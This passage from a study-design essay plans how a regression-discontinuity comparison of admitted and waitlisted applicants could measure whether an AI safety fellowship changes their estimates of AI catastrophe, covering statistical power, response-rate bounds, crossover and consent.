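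Stacking the lists is safe only if the analysis compares people within the same list. Suppose a theory stream makes 2 offers and waitlists 4 people, and all six put the chance of catastrophe at 40%. An empirical stream makes 8 offers and waitlists 2 people, and all ten put it at 20%. When the lists are pooled, the people with offers average 24% and the waitlisted people 33%. This 9-point gap exists before the fellowship begins, but it would look as if the fellowship had lowered estimates, even though the difference within each list is zero.

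*Multi-Cutoff RD Designs with Observations Located at Each Cutoff* (Fort, Ichino et al., 2022) shows that a subtler version of this problem affects even people very close to the cutoff. When a program offers places down a ranked list until they run out, the last person admitted sits exactly on that list's cutoff. That person gives a small list more weight just above the cutoff than just below it, so the mix of lists differs between the two sides.

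Fort and colleagues tested the remedies on admissions to 1,729 Romanian high schools. The estimated effect of a more selective school on exam grades was 0.014 when they pooled all the applicants and 0.025 when they left out the person on each cutoff. When they gave each school its own average (a fixed effect), the estimates were more precise, at 0.023 with that person and 0.024 without. They warn against measuring distance from the cutoff in ranks instead of scores without fixed effects, unless the lists are very long. MATS has only ranks, so it needs fixed effects. It could also ask mentors to score each person out of 100.

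Bechichi and Kenedi used both rank distance and fixed effects. For MATS, a simplified version of their model with the baseline answer added would be

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \tau A_{ij} + \beta d_{ij} + \delta B_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Y is the later catastrophe estimate of applicant i on list j, μ is the average level for that list, A is 1 for people with an offer and 0 for waitlisted people, d is their distance in ranks from the last person to get an offer, B is their baseline estimate, and τ is the effect of an offer. Each applicant should count once, on the list where they ranked highest relative to the cutoff. The French model also let the slope β differ above and below the cutoff, but we cannot estimate a separate slope from one or two waitlisted people on a list.

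If a stream makes offers until its places are full, the last person to get an offer must have accepted it, so people above the cutoff will be a little more eager on average than those below it. Bechichi and Kenedi dropped that last person from every list. Doing so at MATS could remove about 40 of the 126 people with offers, so it seems sensible to run the analysis both with and without them.

### How small an effect the study could detect

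Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true effect has a given size. The smallest effect that meets this standard, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$\text{smallest detectable effect} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_W}}\,\sqrt{D}$$

σ is the spread of catastrophe estimates, and ρ is the correlation between baseline and follow-up answers. n_A is the number of people with offers who reply, and n_W is the number of people on the waitlist who reply. D is a penalty for using a cutoff to decide who gets in, and it equals 1 if a lottery decides instead.

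No one has published σ or ρ for fellowship applicants, so this design assumes a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7. For comparison, answers spread evenly from 0 to 100% would have a standard deviation of 29 points. If all 189 people reply, the formula without controlling for the baseline gives 2.80 × 25 × √(1/126 + 1/63), or 10.8 points. Controlling for the baseline multiplies this by √(1 − 0.49), or 0.71, giving 7.7 points. Subtracting the baseline instead would give 8.4 points.

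| Assumption | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone replies, no baseline | 10.8 points |
| Everyone replies, with baseline | 7.7 points |
| 88 people with offers and 32 waitlisted people reply, with baseline | 10.3 points |
| The same, with a cutoff penalty of 2.75 | 17.1 points |
| The same, with ten cohorts pooled | 5.4 points |

The penalty arises because people with high ranks get the offers. If people with offers are more worried a year later, the model has to work out how much of that belongs to the rank and how much to the offer, and the two are closely related. Schochet's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) gives the penalty as

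$$D = \frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

where r is the correlation between the score and the offer. With normally distributed scores and half the people above the cutoff, r is about 0.8 and D is 2.75, so a study needs 2.75 times as many people as a lottery would. MATS makes offers to two thirds of the people it ranks, and the penalty at that split is 2.46 for normal scores and 2.97 for evenly spread ones. Those figures would change the 17.1 points to 16.2 or 17.8. Very short lists are worse. On a list of three people with two offers, the formula gives 4, which would raise the result to 20.6 points.

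These penalties assume that later beliefs rise in a straight line with the score and that the programme affects everyone equally. The report on education evaluations describes them as probably a lower bound. In *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, Deke and Dragoset used data from four published education studies and found that 9 to 17 times as many pupils or schools were needed, mainly because researchers discarded people far from the cutoff. At those rates, ten pooled MATS cohorts could detect effects of about 10 to 13 points. The lower penalties are probably closer to the truth here, because MATS's lists are so short that researchers would have little to discard.

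One cohort is therefore too small. If the true effect were 4 points, as in the earlier invented example, the study would need about 18 cohorts with 120 replies each. If a single cohort showed a 4-point effect, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, so the fellowship could be lowering estimates by 8 points or raising them by 16. MATS recruited for summer 2026, autumn 2026 and winter 2027. At that pace, ten cohorts would take more than three years, plus two more for the last follow-up. Pooling several fellowships would be faster.

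The small size of the waitlisted group limits the precision. If mentors ranked 63 more people, doubling the waitlist to 126, and half of the waitlist replied, the detectable effect for one cohort would fall from 17.1 to about 13.7 points. Dropping the last person with an offer from each list would matter much less, raising the detectable effect before the cutoff penalty only from 10.3 to about 10.9 points. The result also depends heavily on the assumed correlation. The 10.3 points become 12.5 if ρ is 0.5 and 6.3 if ρ is 0.9. A pilot survey could replace the assumptions with real figures, and *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026), a free software package, can then redo the calculation from the data.

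### When waitlisted people reply less often

The 88 replies from people with offers and 32 from waitlisted people correspond to response rates of 70% and 51%. The gap between the rates is a bigger problem than the low rates themselves, because the 88 include some people who replied only because they felt they owed the programme something, and the waitlisted group includes nobody like them.

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for this situation while studying Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The government had assigned applicants at random, but Lee could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had a job. The method removes the extra people from the group with more observations. Nobody knows which people are extra, so it does the calculation twice, once assuming that they gave the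 highest answers and once assuming that they gave the lowest. With response rates r_A and r_W, the share to remove from the people with offers is

$$p = \frac{r_A - r_W}{r_A} = \frac{0.698 - 0.508}{0.698} = 0.273$$

or 24 of the 88. Suppose that their catastrophe estimates rose by 10 points on average since the baseline and the waitlisted group's rose by 6, for an apparent effect of 4 points. If individual changes are roughly normally distributed, the assumed spread and correlation give them a standard deviation of 19 points. Removing the 24 largest rises cuts the average among people with offers from 10 to about 1, and removing the 24 smallest raises it to about 19. The effect could therefore lie anywhere between −5 and +13 points, before allowing for chance.

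A few more replies would help a great deal:

| Waitlisted people who reply | People with offers to remove | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 63 | 24 of 88 | −5 to +13 points |
| 40 of 63 | 8 of 88 | +0.5 to +7.5 points |
| 44 of 63 | 0 of 88 | +4 points |

In the last row the response rates are equal, so there is nobody to remove. In Lee's study, wages were missing for 54% of people ninety weeks after they joined, yet the estimated effect lay between 4.2% and 4.3% because the two groups were about equally likely to have jobs. After four years, a method that assumed nothing about the missing wages put the effect between −75% and +80%. For a catastrophe estimate, which must lie between 0 and 100%, the same method would leave a range 79 points wide at these response rates. The programme should therefore direct its reminders, telephone calls and any extra payments to whichever group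 has the lower response rate.

Lee's bounds assume that an offer never makes anyone less likely to reply. An unhappy fellow who ignores the survey, but would have answered it from the waitlist, breaks this assumption. Newer versions of the method allow an offer to raise reply rates for some kinds of people and lower them for others, provided that baseline data can tell these groups apart. The bounds also describe only people who would reply whether or not they got in. Lee derived them for a randomised experiment, so a study with a cutoff has to apply them to applicants close to the cutoff or to answers already adjusted for rank.

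### Joining another programme instead

Many waitlisted MATS applicants will take a similar fellowship elsewhere, take a BlueDot course or get into the next MATS cohort. Each follow-up survey should record which programmes they have joined and when. Without that information, a small difference at the cutoff could mean either that fellowships don't change beliefs or that most waitlisted people had also done one.

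*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (Mountjoy, 2025) shows how common such alternatives can be. Mountjoy compared applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoffs of the 35 public universities in Texas. Among those whose enrolment depended on the decision, half would have gone to another four-year institution if rejected, and only 6% would not have entered higher education. His overall estimates therefore mix the effect of attending any four-year university with the effect of attending a more selective one. He separated the two using whether each applicant had an offer from another public university in Texas, along with an assumption about how the groups' outcomes compare. He found that attending any four-year university had the larger effect.

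A fellowship study could copy this by asking fellows and waitlisted applicants which other offers they held at the time of the decision. Among people with another offer, MATS replaces a rival fellowship, so comparing fellows with waitlisted applicants shows whether MATS changes beliefs more than its competitors do. Among people without one, the comparison is closer to the effect of doing any fellowship. Explaining why AI safety researchers worry so much requires knowing the effect of the programmes as a whole, which a comparison between two of them doesn't measure.

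Crossover also weakens the study. With the 60-point jump in participation from the earlier invented example, the 17.1 points for one cohort become 28.5, and the 5.4 points for ten cohorts become 9.0. In an example from the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a lottery needs 264 people, while a cutoff study with the same 60-point jump and a penalty of 9 needs 6,568.

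### The effect of being turned down

A short extra survey about two weeks after the decision, before the programme starts, could help separate the effect of being rejected from the effect of the fellowship. If the outside group surveyed both accepted and rejected applicants then, any gap that had opened between them could not come from the fellowship's teaching. Some of it might come from fellows reading to prepare, so the survey should ask about that too.

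Programmes could also study rejection directly by randomly varying their rejection letters. Some fellowships already send near-miss applicants a more encouraging letter, with advice and a list of other programmes. In summer 2026, MATS had about 615 applicants whom mentors reviewed but did not rank. It could send half of them its usual letter and half a more encouraging one, both truthful. If half of each group answered a survey a year later, the comparison could detect a difference of about 6 points. A clear difference would suggest that part of the gap between fellows and waitlisted applicants comes from how the programme rejects applicants. Finding no difference would be less informative, since both letters are still rejections.

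### News between surveys

AI news will change many people's estimates over two years, but comparing fellows with waitlisted applicants removes its effect as long as it influences both groups equally. If fellows answer on the first day and waitlisted applicants only after three reminders, an alarming model release in between will affect only the waitlisted applicants' answers. The outside group running the survey should close each round after two or three weeks, record the date of every reply, and check whether the result holds among people who answered in the same week.

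News can also change the size of the effect. A fellowship may shift people's views more in a quiet year than in one when every applicant has been reading about AI for months. Pooling ten cohorts would average the effect over several years of news, and that average may not describe any one cohort well. The model should include a separate average for each list in each cohort, so that a year when applicants were more worried and many received offers does not look like an effect of the fellowship.

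The question about an unrelated disaster gives a rough check on whether the change is specific to AI. If fellows' estimates of the chance of nuclear war rise as much as their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, the programme may have made them gloomier in general, or more willing to write down large numbers.

### Consent

Applicants should consent to the whole study in the baseline survey, including the follow-ups and the linking of their answers to their admission rank. Nobody knows the admission decisions at that point, so they cannot affect who consents. Refusing must not affect an application, and MATS should not learn who refused.

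The outside group should publish only pooled figures, because a result for a stream with one waitlisted person would reveal that person's answer to anyone who knew the list. European data protection law gives extra protection to data about political opinions and philosophical beliefs, which might include views on whether AI will end humanity. Rejected applicants should be able to leave the study with one click, since some will not want a yearly reminder of a programme that turned them down.

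### Courses without a cutoff

An open course that takes nearly everyone who is suitable has no near-miss applicants to study, but it can randomise when people start. Suppose a BlueDot-style course accepts 1,000 people and randomly assigns half to begin in March and half in June. Everyone answers the baseline survey in February, before learning their start date, and again in May, after the first group has finished and before the second has begun. Because start dates are assigned at random, the cutoff penalty disappears. With the same spread and correlation as before, about 313 replies from each group would be enough to detect an effect of 4 points. That is a response rate of 63%, which would take some effort to reach.

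The delay is a minor inconvenience to participants, but it limits the study in two ways. The comparison ends when the second group starts in June, so it can measure the effect at the end of the course but not a year later. A longer delay for a small random group would extend the comparison, though more of that group would lose interest or take another course. People who are waiting may also behave differently from people who never applied. Some will read the free materials early, which makes the course look less effective. Others will put off reading because they know the course is coming, which makes it look more effective.

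A course with more suitable applicants than places can put them in a random order and make offers down the list. *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists* (2015) shows that applicants who eventually get an offer are still not comparable with those who don't, because offers stop when somebody accepts the last place, as happens with MATS's lists. Researchers can instead compare everyone who got an offer in the first round, whether or not they accepted, with everyone below them on the list. The paper's preferred method keeps the original two groups, those who ever got an offer and those who never did, but reweights them. In simulations, it gave more precise results than the first-round comparison.

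### Better arguments or social pressure

Even if the study works and finds, across ten cohorts, that an offer raises catastrophe estimates by 8 points two years later, the cutoff comparison would not show why. The fellows may have met better arguments and evidence than they could have found alone. They may also have been influenced by spending three months among people who find the risk obvious, and then by taking jobs that make more sense if the risk is large.

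Bechichi and Kenedi faced a similar puzzle when they found that pupils follow older schoolmates into the same degree programmes, so they looked at who followed whom. Pupils who shared the older student's main teacher followed more often, which suggested the teacher's influence, and girls followed girls more than they followed boys, which suggested role models. A fellowship could ask its mentors before the programme how likely they think a catastrophe is, then check whether fellows move towards their mentors' estimates. If fellows whose mentors say 5% become less worried while fellows whose mentors say 60% become more worried, the mentor matters more than any arguments common to the whole programme. But this pattern would not show whether mentors changed fellows' minds by arguing well or because fellows needed their approval.

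To narrow the possibilities, the survey could also ask respondents to state the best argument against their own view and have people who don't know who was admitted mark the answers. Fellows who became more worried and also better at explaining the sceptics' case have probably learned something. If fellows' short-term predictions about AI are more accurate than those of waitlisted applicants, their knowledge has improved, although someone can predict next year's models well and still be wrong about extinction.

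Social influence is also not always a mistake. A fellow who raises their estimate because forty researchers they respect are worried is treating those researchers' judgement as evidence. This is reasonable if the researchers reached it independently, but much less reasonable if most of them became worried at an earlier fellowship by deferring to the people around them.
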